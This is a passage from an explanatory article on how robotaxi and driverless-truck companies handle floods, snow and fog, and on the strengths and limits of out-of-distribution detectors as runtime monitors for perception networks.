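But B varies with the situation. A car stopped in a quiet street does little harm, but one stopped in the last open lane of a flooded road can hold up hundreds of people, possibly including an ambulance. The harm also grows when many cars stop together. This had already happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights and, according to Semafor, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that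 Waymo cars blocked traffic there again on 4 July, and that some had dead batteries and had to be towed.

Stopping in front of a real flood is also risky, because the water may rise around the car. The best response is often to turn round or reverse while the road behind is still dry. In Atlanta, Knudsen's car twice needed a remote agent's help to do this. Remote help becomes scarce in a storm, when every car may need it at once. Frazer could not reach support and suspected that too many people were calling. His car stopped about every nine minutes. If each stop had taken three minutes of an agent's time, one agent could have handled only three such cars.

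### Keeping cars off the road by forecast

If Waymo withdraws its cars before the rain arrives, they don't need to recognise a flood, estimate its depth or choose a response. Withdrawal also protects against failures nobody has identified yet, as long as they happen in the weather that prompts the withdrawal. That is a considerable advantage for Waymo, which still has no final software remedy.

Waymo has paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area earlier for some storms than for others. In December 2025 it stopped service after a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). On 18 November 2026 it fully paused service only after streets had flooded. For the next storm, Waymo announced on Sunday 22 November that it would pause from 4 a.m. on Monday, citing forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories (ABC News, 2026,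 *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Waymo called the decision proactive, while the mayor said the company had agreed to it (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

Pausing service early matters because the cars need passable roads to finish their trips and return to a depot. If the pause begins only when the water appears, they can get stranded in it.

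The measure depends on advance warning, however, and the Atlanta flood came before any alert. Local conditions can also differ from those at the nearest weather station. Waymo (2022) notes that these stations are typically at airports, and that the weather can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district.

Flooding depends on drainage as well as rain, so even a perfect rain forecast would not reliably predict which roads will flood. Two inches of rain on a hectare of paved ground is about 510 cubic metres of water. If it all runs towards an underpass with a flat floor of 450 square metres and the drains carry away 90% of it, the remaining water is 11 centimetres deep. If leaves block some of the drains and they carry away only 60%, the water is 45 centimetres deep, enough to float the car in the earlier example. A company could reduce this uncertainty with records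 of past floods and water gauges at low points, or by closing a street to the whole fleet as soon as one car finds water there.

A weather restriction doesn't protect against floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, so the car still has to handle the water correctly. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked Waymo how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and the company did not answer.

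False alarms lead to unnecessary pauses in service. Suppose a city has flood alerts on 20 days in a year, and its streets flood on four of those days and on one day without an alert. Pausing on every alert day avoids four of the five flood days but also cancels service on 16 days when the cars could have run. The San Francisco pause began on a Monday that the mayor had recommended for errands and holiday travel because the worst weather was due later. But city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential trips, so some of the lost rides would not have taken place anyway.

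When robotaxi service is paused, some passengers will drive themselves, which may not be safer. During the 18 November storm, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in flood water elsewhere in San Francisco. A full assessment would compare the harm a pause prevents with the harm on the trips that replace robotaxi rides, but no such comparison seems to be available for these storms.

According to TTNews, Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who criticised the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition, called a pause the responsible choice in the short term. But he argued that a robotaxi service cannot keep failing in bad weather, because the rest of the world has to keep working in it. Parked cars also collect no data on flooded streets, and Smith expects Waymo to need much more of it, probably from a lot of driving, some of it manual and supervised.

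## How companies test a driverless car for a new climate

If a company parks its cars in every storm, it doesn't learn whether they could have handled the weather. Waymo's test cars had driven in snowy parts of the United States for years before the company offered rides in a city with a snowy winter. It began public service in that city, Denver, on 1 September 2026.

### Waymo's four steps

In October 2025 Waymo described how it prepares for snow, starting by classifying the conditions. Falling snow ranges from a light dusting to a whiteout, the road may be covered or have icy patches, and snow builds up along the roadside. These three factors vary separately, so the tests have to cover combinations of them. A sunny morning after a storm can have clear air, black ice and high snowbanks, while the first minutes of a heavy snowfall have poor visibility but good grip on the road. With four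 levels of each factor, there are 64 combinations, not counting differences in darkness or traffic.

To collect examples, Waymo drove in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and it reported tens of thousands of miles in snow. That is less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million driverless miles it reported in the same post. Waymo does not state how many of the snowy miles had a person at the wheel, so the two figures may cover different kinds of driving. The snow total is respectable by human standards, since someone who drives 500 snowy miles a year needs 50 years to reach 25,000. It may be enough to train a network to recognize slush, but it is very little for measuring how often rare crashes happen.

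Companies then design for these conditions. Waymo's sixth-generation system, which in Denver runs in an electric van called the Ojai, has heated, self-cleaning sensors. Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* (2026) reports that Waymo also wrote new radar algorithms for tracking objects in rain and snow and redesigned the lidar to penetrate weather.

Those changes help the car see, but they don't keep it from sliding. At 30 mph, the car in the earlier pedestrian example needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop on dry asphalt and 20 metres on a slick wet street. It needs 45 metres on packed snow if it can brake at 2 m/s², and 90 metres on ice if it can brake at 1 m/s². To stop within 20 metres, it would have to slow to 20 mph on the snow and 14 mph on the ice.

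The software therefore has to estimate grip before it needs to brake. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". When one Waymo car encounters a slippery patch, it sends the location to the others, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*. The warning can't help the first car, and it helps the others only until the ice melts or forms somewhere else.

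Waymo then validates the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On a closed course, engineers can repeatedly make a car lose traction away from other traffic, but only on ice they have placed themselves. Simulation continues through the summer and covers weather too rare to wait for, such as the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. Public roads can produce effects that the simulator leaves out, but only in the weather that occurs during testing.

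The last step is to expand service, with what Waymo calls "clear guidelines about when our vehicles will operate based on local conditions". Waymo does not appear to have published those guidelines or the results of its snow tests, so outsiders don't know how well the cars must perform before service expands.

### Denver's snowless test winter

Waymo's first cars in Denver were a dozen electric Jaguars, according to Westword's *Buckle Up*. They began mapping the city in September 2025 with employees in the driver's seat. Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century.

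Denver is normally much snowier than anywhere Waymo had carried passengers before. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives an average of about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. The 30-year normal at Denver's airport is only 47 inches, so the size of the change depends on where and when snowfall is measured.

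In March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars driving through winter weather in six cities. According to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026), the Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while the clips from Denver, Detroit and New York show harder conditions. The videos show that the cars can drive in such weather at least some of the time, but because Waymo chose the clips, they can't show how often an employee had to take over.

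On 8 July, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that it would soon drive in Denver with nobody behind the wheel, at first for employees only. In late August, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the vans had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove around empty. The driverless stage before the public launch therefore seems to have fallen entirely in summer. If so, any test car that drove through snow in Denver had an employee on board who could take over.

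Waymo started with a small fleet in Denver, which limits its exposure in the first winter. "Dozens" of cars serve 60 square miles (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*), out of a US fleet of roughly 4,000 in May (Quartz, 2026). Waymo plans to expand the Denver fleet to hundreds (Westword, 2026, *We tried Denver’s new Waymo self-driving taxis*).

### When snow falls in Denver

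TNW reports that Waymo did not say at the launch whether its cars would drive in snow. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes months of validation on local streets but does not mention snow.

Waymo's earlier statements suggest two different rules for when to pause service. When the company still served only five cities, a spokesperson told Smart Cities Dive that in the immediate future it would "pause operations if weather conditions are outside of the scope of our technology". *Is Waymo ready for winter?* says pauses are rare and meant for times when the roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home. On an ordinary snowy workday, when most people in Denver still drive, the robotaxis might stop under the first rule but would keep running under the second.

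The Colorado Sun confirmed in a fact check that Waymo intended to serve Denver in winter. But most winter days there have no snowfall, so Waymo could do that and still pause for every storm. In MPR News's *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), a researcher named Rajamani said there would probably be a threshold beyond which the cars won't run. The best-supported guess is that Waymo decides storm by storm, as it does for heavy rain in San Francisco. It told Westword that it monitors conditions in real time and adjusts its operations.

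Waymo has combined readings from its cars into a map of fog moving through San Francisco. A similar map of snow could let the company suspend service in one hilly district of Denver while its cars keep driving in the rest of the city.

Anyone with the Waymo app can record when rides become unavailable and compare those times with weather records. A winter of this data would show roughly how bad the weather has to get before Waymo stops offering rides, though some of the gaps would come from high demand or faults unrelated to weather. The data would not show how safely the cars drive in milder conditions.

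Colorado doesn't require Waymo to disclose the limit. According to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025), a 2017 state law requires driverless cars only to follow state and federal driving laws and bars cities from adding their own rules. Taxi companies have challenged part of Waymo's state permitting, partly on safety grounds, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026).

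Waymo has announced service for Detroit and lists it among its current or future locations. But Denver was only its 14th city with public rides, and Prentzel reports that Waymo had released no schedule for the next 20. Service in Toronto is less certain, and Vaughan's post for a law firm, *Self-Driving Car Service, Waymo, has Eyes on Toronto*, calls Waymo's future there unclear. In October, Hughes (2026) reported in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* that experts consider the problems of snow solvable with more training data and time. Outside researchers already have public winter recordings from the Toronto region in the Boreas and CADC datasets. They can use these to test their own detectors on the region's snowy streets, but they can't test Waymo's detectors.

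### Tesla, Aurora and May Mobility

Tesla and Waymo cars were both on Detroit's streets by November 2026, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (FSD) wherever they live, so Tesla may well have recorded far more snowy miles than Waymo. But drivers who distrust FSD in a blizzard will switch it off, so the worst conditions are probably underrepresented in Tesla's data.

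In the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *Self-driving vehicles aren't yet ready for Toronto winters*, roboticist Steven Waslander objected to using customers as safety drivers, since they have little or no training and must discover the software's limits for themselves. He also cited a video from Edmonton of a Tesla sliding at every stop sign. The video shows one car running early software, and the car may have seen the signs but misjudged its grip.

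Tesla has given conflicting accounts of how well its driver assistance works in bad weather. Its owner's manuals list snow, heavy rain and fog among the conditions in which the system may not work as intended, but in a post that US regulators have questioned, the company claims that FSD can drive in whiteouts. Data on how often drivers take over per mile at different levels of snowfall would help show which account is more accurate, but Tesla does not appear to publish it.

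Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, first restricted its operational design domain (ODD) and then widened it to include worse weather. It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, in daytime and fair weather. It later added night driving, and by early 2026 it said the lorries could also run in rain. Rain is a serious test at motorway speed. If a loaded lorry can brake at 3.5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 120 metres to stop from 65 mph, and it may have to see that far through another lorry's spray.

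Aurora has published the framework of its safety case, a structured argument that its lorries are acceptably safe. The framework sets out the claims that Aurora must support, for example that the lorry drives proficiently and responds safely to faults. Aurora keeps the detailed evidence private, so an outsider can check that the argument covers safety in rain, but not how heavy the test rain was or how many errors the lorries made in it.

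May Mobility, a developer of automated vans, keeps a person on board in Eden Prairie, Minnesota. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that the service had given nearly 20,000 people free rides between 127 preset stops. An engineer who takes control of the van said this usually happens because it can't determine exactly where it is. Snow could make this problem more common, since ploughed banks change the shapes that a lidar scan has to match against a stored map. Counting takeovers on snowy and clear days over the same route would test this.

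All these companies have disclosed something about where or when they drive. Comparing them would require miles, takeovers and collisions broken down by snowfall and road surface, which none of them appears to have published.

### What the standards require

None of the main safety standards sets a weather performance threshold, such as a minimum distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian in heavy snow. The standards cover how to look for weaknesses, describe driving conditions and argue that a car is safe.

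ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a lidar that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may be working as designed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light snow on a ploughed street, which the car has handled in many tests | Slush that covers the lidar's window |
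| Unknown | An untested mix of sleet and low sun that the car would handle | An untested mix of snowbanks and shadows that would hide a child from the car |

When developers know a scenario is unsafe, they improve the car or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through road driving and varied tests. Since nobody can list undiscovered dangers, ISO 21448 requires a developer to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable remaining risk and gather evidence that the system meets them.

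ISO 34503 (2023) provides terms for describing a car's operational design domain (ODD), including conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and the state of the road surface, so a company can be much more precise than "can drive in snow". It builds on PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020 that grades snowfall by visibility: light above 1 kilometre, moderate from 500 metres to 1 kilometre, and heavy below 500 metres. A company could limit snow driving in its ODD to light snow on ploughed roads. That description would be clear and could follow the standard even if the car drove badly in light snow.

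UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case. A company's claim that its car is acceptably safe in Denver in light snow might rest on two further claims, that perception works in light snow and that the car recognises heavier snow in time to stop somewhere safe. Each needs evidence, and an independent assessor must review the whole case. After launch, companies must keep measuring whether their assumptions hold. If the case assumes that a wiper clears the lidar within ten seconds, they should count how often it takes longer. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance and does not require companies to publish the case.

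Existing UN rules come a little closer to setting a threshold. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It requires a system limited to 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, and to have ways of coping when the environment shortens that range, such as slowing down or handing control back. The lidar in the earlier worked example could detect a large surface at 48 metres in fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, but only at 31 metres when the MOR was 50. The regulation would require some response in the denser fog, but it would not require the system to maintain a 46-metre range there.

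A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. A UN working party approved it in January 2026, with a vote by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations planned for June. The draft relies on audits of the manufacturer, a safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. Weather limits come from the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares. The regulation would not by itself change the rules in Denver, because the United States does not take part in the UN type-approval system, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale.

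In the European Union, type approval covers a vehicle's weather limits. According to TNW, Regulation 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in the ODD that the authority approves, and requires the car to reach a minimal risk condition at the boundary. Waymo wants to start service in Munich in late 2027, so a European authority may have to assess a limit that Waymo sets for itself in Denver. California falls between the two. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approves each company's ODD and, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, approved an expanded one for Waymo on 21 November 2025.

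### What one winter can measure

Suppose a severe kind of storm hits a city in one winter out of ten. A company that tests there for a single winter has a 90% chance of missing it. If the company tests in 20 such cities that winter and their storms are independent, the chance of seeing no such storm falls to 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But neighbouring cities share their weather. If the 20 cities fall into five independent regions, and all the cities in a region get the same storms, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

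Testing in several regions proved valuable in the winter of 2025–26. Denver was dry, but Waymo said its cars met heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). Even Denver's mild winter was useful for some tests. Eran Ofir, who runs another developer, Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive that winter also brings long nights and a low sun that can blind cameras.

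Test miles are also spread unevenly across mild and severe conditions. In the example below, a company drives 50,000 test miles in snow, mostly on lightly covered streets. Its cars then drive another 50,000 miles in a harsher winter. For each condition, the rate of serious errors is the same in both winters.

| Snow | Error rate | Test miles | Expected test errors | Miles in harsh winter | Expected errors in harsh winter |
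|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 in 100,000 miles | 45,000 | 0.45 | 30,000 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 1 in 10,000 miles | 4,500 | 0.45 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Heavy | 1 in 500 miles | 500 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| All | – | 50,000 | 1.9 | 50,000 | 11.8 |

The average error rate rises from one error in about 26,000 miles to one in about 4,200, although the car is no worse. This is covariate shift between testing and service. The test might also give little warning, because if errors occur independently, there is a 37% chance that the 500 miles in heavy snow will produce none.

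To correct for the mix of weather in its tests, a company can measure the error rate at each level of severity and weight it by how often that level is expected in the new city. But it needs enough miles in heavy snow to measure the error rate there. Waymo's trips to the Upper Peninsula make sense because its cars can encounter heavy snow sooner there than in ordinary city driving. The data may still be biased, because a responsible company might keep its test drivers home in the worst storms.

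Every substantial change to the system makes older test miles less informative. Waymo gathered snowy miles over years, while its sensors and software were changing. In Denver, passengers now ride in the Ojai, which arrived months after the Jaguars. Engineers can still replay old recordings through new software to check whether it detects the same pedestrians. But the new sensors would have recorded somewhat different data, and the people in a recording can't react when the new software brakes earlier than the old.

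Replay can at least show which evidence needs replacing. If a new version makes the same decisions as the old one in 950 of 1,000 recorded snow scenes, the old results are still reasonably good evidence for those 950. But the other 50 may include most of the dangerous scenes, so the share of the safety evidence that still applies may be much lower than 95%.

### Whether experience transfers between cities

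Waymo has responded to doubts about Denver's dry winter by saying that it doesn't train a separate driver for each city. A spokesperson, Sandy Karp, told Westword that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet", whether it learns in a Minneapolis snowstorm or a Florida cold spell. Waymo announced in *From the road* (November 2025) that it was starting to drive in Minneapolis with a mix of Jaguars and the newer vans.

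Part of this argument is very plausible. A snowflake 5 metres from the lidar returns the same sort of echo in Michigan as in Colorado, and slush on a lens blocks light in the same way. A network trained to handle either in one city should not need retraining from scratch for the next.

Waymo's record also suggests that a driving system can transfer between cities. The company has expanded to 14 cities, and in its Denver announcement it reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers have. But Denver, its first city with real snowfall, had been open to the public for less than a month when Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million driverless miles on 24 September. Those miles are good evidence that a system can move from Phoenix to Atlanta, but they provide very little evidence about driving in heavy snow.

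Academic experiments suggest that training in one kind of weather helps only partly in another. In the Swiss camera tests, training on fog improved performance in snow, but less than training on snow did. Waymo's networks and data are far larger, so those tests don't predict its results. They are still a reason to include real snow of the relevant severity in the training data, even if it comes from a city other than Denver.

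Other parts of winter driving vary by city, because cities plough different streets first, pile the snow in different places and close different roads. PhillyVoice reports that in March 2026 Waymo was still learning "how each city responds to snow" and was adjusting pickup points for snowbanks. A car that has learned to recognise snowbanks in Detroit still has to learn which lanes they cover in Denver.

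Cars that run the same software share its faults as well as its improvements. The flood recall, for instance, covered the whole driverless fleet. If the software misjudges some kind of icy road, cars in Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis could all make the same mistake in the same week.

Waymo could test its claim about transfer by leaving one snowy city's recordings out of training, then measuring how the system performs there. Repeating this for other snowy cities would show how much performance varies, and adding the missing recordings back would show how much local data helps. If they barely helped, a dry test winter in Denver would matter much less. Waymo has driven in enough snowy cities to run this experiment and may already have done so, but it does not appear to have published any results.

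## Automatic detection of unfamiliar input

Developers cannot test a driverless car in all the weather it will meet. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a runtime monitor meant for untested weather. It scores how closely each input resembles the training data and raises an alarm when the resemblance is too weak. Developers can build one without examples of the new weather.

### Five ways to score an input

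Before a network chooses a class, it computes a raw score for each one, f₁ to f_K. The maximum softmax probability turns these into probabilities and takes the largest:

softmax score = max exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

The energy score uses the same raw scores but depends on their overall size:

energy score = log Σ exp(f_c)

For both, a low value suggests unfamiliar input. In this example, a network labels three patches of a street.

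| Patch | Raw scores for road, pedestrian, car | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10, 4, 2 | 99.7% | 10.0 |
| Foggy | 5, −1, −3 | 99.7% | 5.0 |
| Clear but ambiguous | 10, 9.5, 2 | 62% | 10.5 |

The fog has lowered all three raw scores by 5. The softmax score depends only on the differences between them, so it doesn't change, while the energy score halves. On the ambiguous patch, the network scores road and pedestrian almost equally, so the softmax score drops, but the energy score is slightly higher than for the ordinary clear patch. With alarm thresholds of 80% for softmax and 8 for energy, the softmax detector would flag only the ambiguous patch and the energy detector only the foggy one.

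The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features, the list of numbers z that it computes from an image before classifying it. If the training images have mean features μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. A change of 10 is five standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but only one for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

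An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If network m gives the probabilities p_m, and p̄ is their average over M networks, a common measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. If one network is certain of "road" and another is certain of "pedestrian", the disagreement is 1 bit. If both give each class 50%, it is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. Networks trained on the same clear streets may also agree on the same mistake in fog. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* found that ensembles improved the labelling of street scenes but did not reliably correct the networks' confidence under fog and other corruptions. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares perception models of different kinds, which should share fewer mistakes. Its first evaluation was only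 qualitative, and did not test whether the car switches to its fallback after an alarm.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. For an image x and its rebuilt version x̂, the error is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared pixel differences. An autoencoder trained on clear streets should do worse on scenes it hasn't learned to compress. But thick fog is smooth and easy to compress, so a foggy image may have a lower error than an image of a busy street in sunshine.

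### Tests on driving images

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance, in per cent, that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A detector that guesses at random would score 50.

Two papers report a false positive rate called FPR95 but define it differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and reports the false alarm rate, the percentage of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) sets it to accept 95% of familiar images and reports the miss rate, the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar.

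Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, trained a segmentation network called U3HS on the clear-weather scenes of Cityscapes. They averaged the network's internal features over each image and modelled the density of the training images in feature space. An image in a sparse region counts as unfamiliar, much like one with a large Mahalanobis distance. They compared this method with the network's uncertainty averaged over all pixels. Their tests extend the *OpenOOD* benchmark, so the false alarm rates below are presumably measured at 95% detection, as in that benchmark.

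| Test images | AUROC, feature density | False alarms, feature density | AUROC, average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.5 | 64.1% | 50.2 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.1 | 4.5% | 44.6 |
| ACDC (real fog, night, rain and snow) | 99.9 | 0.3% | 29.5 |
| A2D2 (another driving dataset) | 99.9 | 0.6% | 37.0 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.8 | 0.8% | 9.5 |

On ACDC, the network's average uncertainty was worse than chance at identifying the bad-weather image in a pair. It was lower for the bad-weather image than for the clear one in about 70% of pairs. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, which hides where in the image the uncertainty lies, and partly to training without any unfamiliar images.

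Feature density seems to detect bad weather in real images almost perfectly, but it scores just as well on A2D2 and the Indian dataset, which the team included as changes of place and camera. ACDC's bad-weather images also differ from Cityscapes in both respects, so the detector could be responding to the location and camera rather than the weather. Running it on ACDC's clear-weather images would test this. If it flags those too, it would raise alarms in Zurich even in clear weather.

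The results are much weaker on Foggy Cityscapes, where only the synthetic fog is new. Schmidt and colleagues also broke these results down by fog density, given below as meteorological optical range (MOR), and measured how well two segmentation networks performed in the same fog.

| MOR | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8 | 84% | 75.8 | 58.8 |
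| 300 m | 87.2 | 45% | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 98.5 | 7% | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The detector works best in the fog that degrades segmentation most. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between detection and segmentation performance, but each is based on three fog levels, and almost any two quantities that change steadily with fog would correlate as strongly. The correlations don't establish that the detector can tell which images the network fails on among those with the same fog level.

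Keser and colleagues kept the detector separate from the driving network. It doesn't need access to the network's internal features, so engineers could use the same detector with any driving network trained on the same images. They modelled the density of Cityscapes images in the features of large, general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. They tested four encoders with five ways of modelling density, and found that this approach identified unfamiliar images better than existing methods.

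Whole-image scores can also miss small patches of damage. Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes onto images to imitate a sensor fault, and could not reliably detect boxes covering less than about 0.7% of the image. A pedestrian 30 metres away fills roughly 0.2% of a Cityscapes image, so a splash of mud could hide the person without changing the score much.

### New weather and new objects

A snowy street and a camel on a sunny street are both unfamiliar to a network trained on German cities in summer, but the car should respond to them differently. In snow, it should slow down and keep recognising other cars. It should steer round the camel without trusting the network's label for it.

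Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is about recognizing new kinds of object. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) pointed out that existing benchmarks either left out known objects with a changed appearance or counted them as OOD. They proposed a harder task, in which a detector must flag new kinds of object while accepting familiar kinds that look different. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits and tested whether detectors could flag letters and pictures of clothing. A detector using the softmax score had an AUROC of 96. When they added digits from other sources, including photographs of house numbers, to the images the detector should accept, its AUROC fell to 36 because it tended to score the restyled digits as more unfamiliar than the letters and clothing.

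Yang and colleagues also tried a score based only on low-level statistics from the network's first layer, which capture an image's style and hardly anything about its content. On the original task this reached 99.8, better than every established method they tested. A detector could therefore look excellent at finding new objects without responding to objects at all. Their own method, SEM, subtracts the style score from a score for the whole image:

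SEM = log p(all features) − log p(style features)

SEM scored 88 on the harder task but 94 on the easier one, slightly below softmax. The subtraction assumes that style and content are independent, which is doubtful on the road because snowy scenes are more likely to contain snowploughs.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The softmax score's AUROC for detecting closely related new classes fell from 76.0 to 60.8 when corrupted and restyled images of known classes also counted as familiar. Most other methods also lost more than 10 points. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors are more sensitive to changed appearance than to new classes, even when the change doesn't alter the network's answer.

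In a car, an alarm is useful when the network can no longer recognise a familiar object, even if a person still could. Zhang and colleagues consider it a fault to flag a blurry image of a dog as unknown, since a person would still call it a dog. But their classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when they added the altered images, so many of the alarms would have been on images that the network got wrong.

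*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) recommends separate detectors for new classes and for changed appearance, such as night driving. This suits a car better than a single score because each alarm can trigger its own response, and each detector can use a different method. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing at detecting closely related new classes, with an AUROC of 55, but the similar feature-density method was far better than the network's uncertainty at detecting changed weather.

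### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Even an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can raise an alarm when perception is working and miss a dangerous failure. Light snow can make every image look strange, so the detector would flag it even if the network still finds every pedestrian. Thin fog may hide a pedestrian 150 metres away but leave the street looking normal, so the detector would not flag it.

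Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside a network's scope, which they define as the set of inputs the network gets right. To measure how far OOD detection falls short of this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using labels that marked which images were unfamiliar. They ran 54 tests, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. In most tests where the unfamiliar images showed new classes, on which the network is always wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images had a changed appearance, and many of its alarms were on images that the network had classified correctly.

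The images were small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, with no street scenes or weather. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of image, as one of the team's examples shows. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly and 80.4% after the team doubled their brightness. With 1,000 images of each kind, the network would make 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of bright images would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but would also raise 804 alarms on correct answers.

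Most input on the road is familiar. If only one image in 100 is bright, the same perfect detector catches just 3% of the errors, and better OOD detection can't raise that figure because the other errors are on ordinary images.

Choosing a detector by how well it spots unfamiliar images can also be a mistake, because it may not be the best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that their rankings on the two tasks differed. When the team removed the training images that the network had misclassified, one detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with the same precision. Without that step, a monitor learns to treat some of the network's known mistakes as normal.

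Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of unexpected obstacles on roads. As the fog thickened, the AUROC of their fog detector rose from 60.5 to 88.2. Meanwhile, the network U3HS became slightly worse at finding the obstacles, but the average precision of another network, Prior2Former, rose slightly, from 66.6 without fog to 69.6 in the densest fog. The same alarm would have been somewhat useful for U3HS and unnecessary for Prior2Former. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) therefore tries to predict which combinations of fog, rain and darkness will make a particular detector on a particular road fall short of its performance requirement.

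Defenders of OOD detection can reply, with some justification, that a measure of familiarity can be a useful early warning without identifying each error. The network in the brightness example was three times as likely to be wrong on a bright image, which in a car would be a good reason to slow down. Keser and colleagues found that segmentation improved when they discarded the images their detector flagged, and improved further as they discarded more. A detector can also raise the alarm before there is a visible hazard, such as when the car enters fog a minute before someone steps into the road.

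How early the warning comes depends on the fog. In the computed fog, Schmidt and colleagues' detector had a tolerable false alarm rate only at an MOR of 150 metres. From 70 mph on dry asphalt, a car that brakes by itself needs about 70 metres to stop, and an obstacle at that distance keeps 25% of its contrast in this fog. A car that must first alert an inattentive driver needs about 164 metres, where an obstacle keeps only 4%. At that speed, the warning might therefore come early enough for a driverless car but not for a handover to a driver.

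The early-warning argument is weakest for thin fog. At an MOR of 600 metres, the detector had to flag 84% of the clear images to catch 95% of the foggy ones. Schmidt and colleagues reply that such fog hardly affects the network. The mIoU supports this, but it averages over whole images, and thin fog mainly affects distant objects, which occupy few pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors.

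### Alarms when harm is rare

As with Tesla's monitor, most alarms are false when harmful errors are rare, and scoring every frame makes the problem worse. Suppose the perception system makes a harmful error in 1 frame in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those frames but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 frames, it raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are true.

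In general, if h is the share of harmful frames, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = D × h / (D × h + F × (1 − h))

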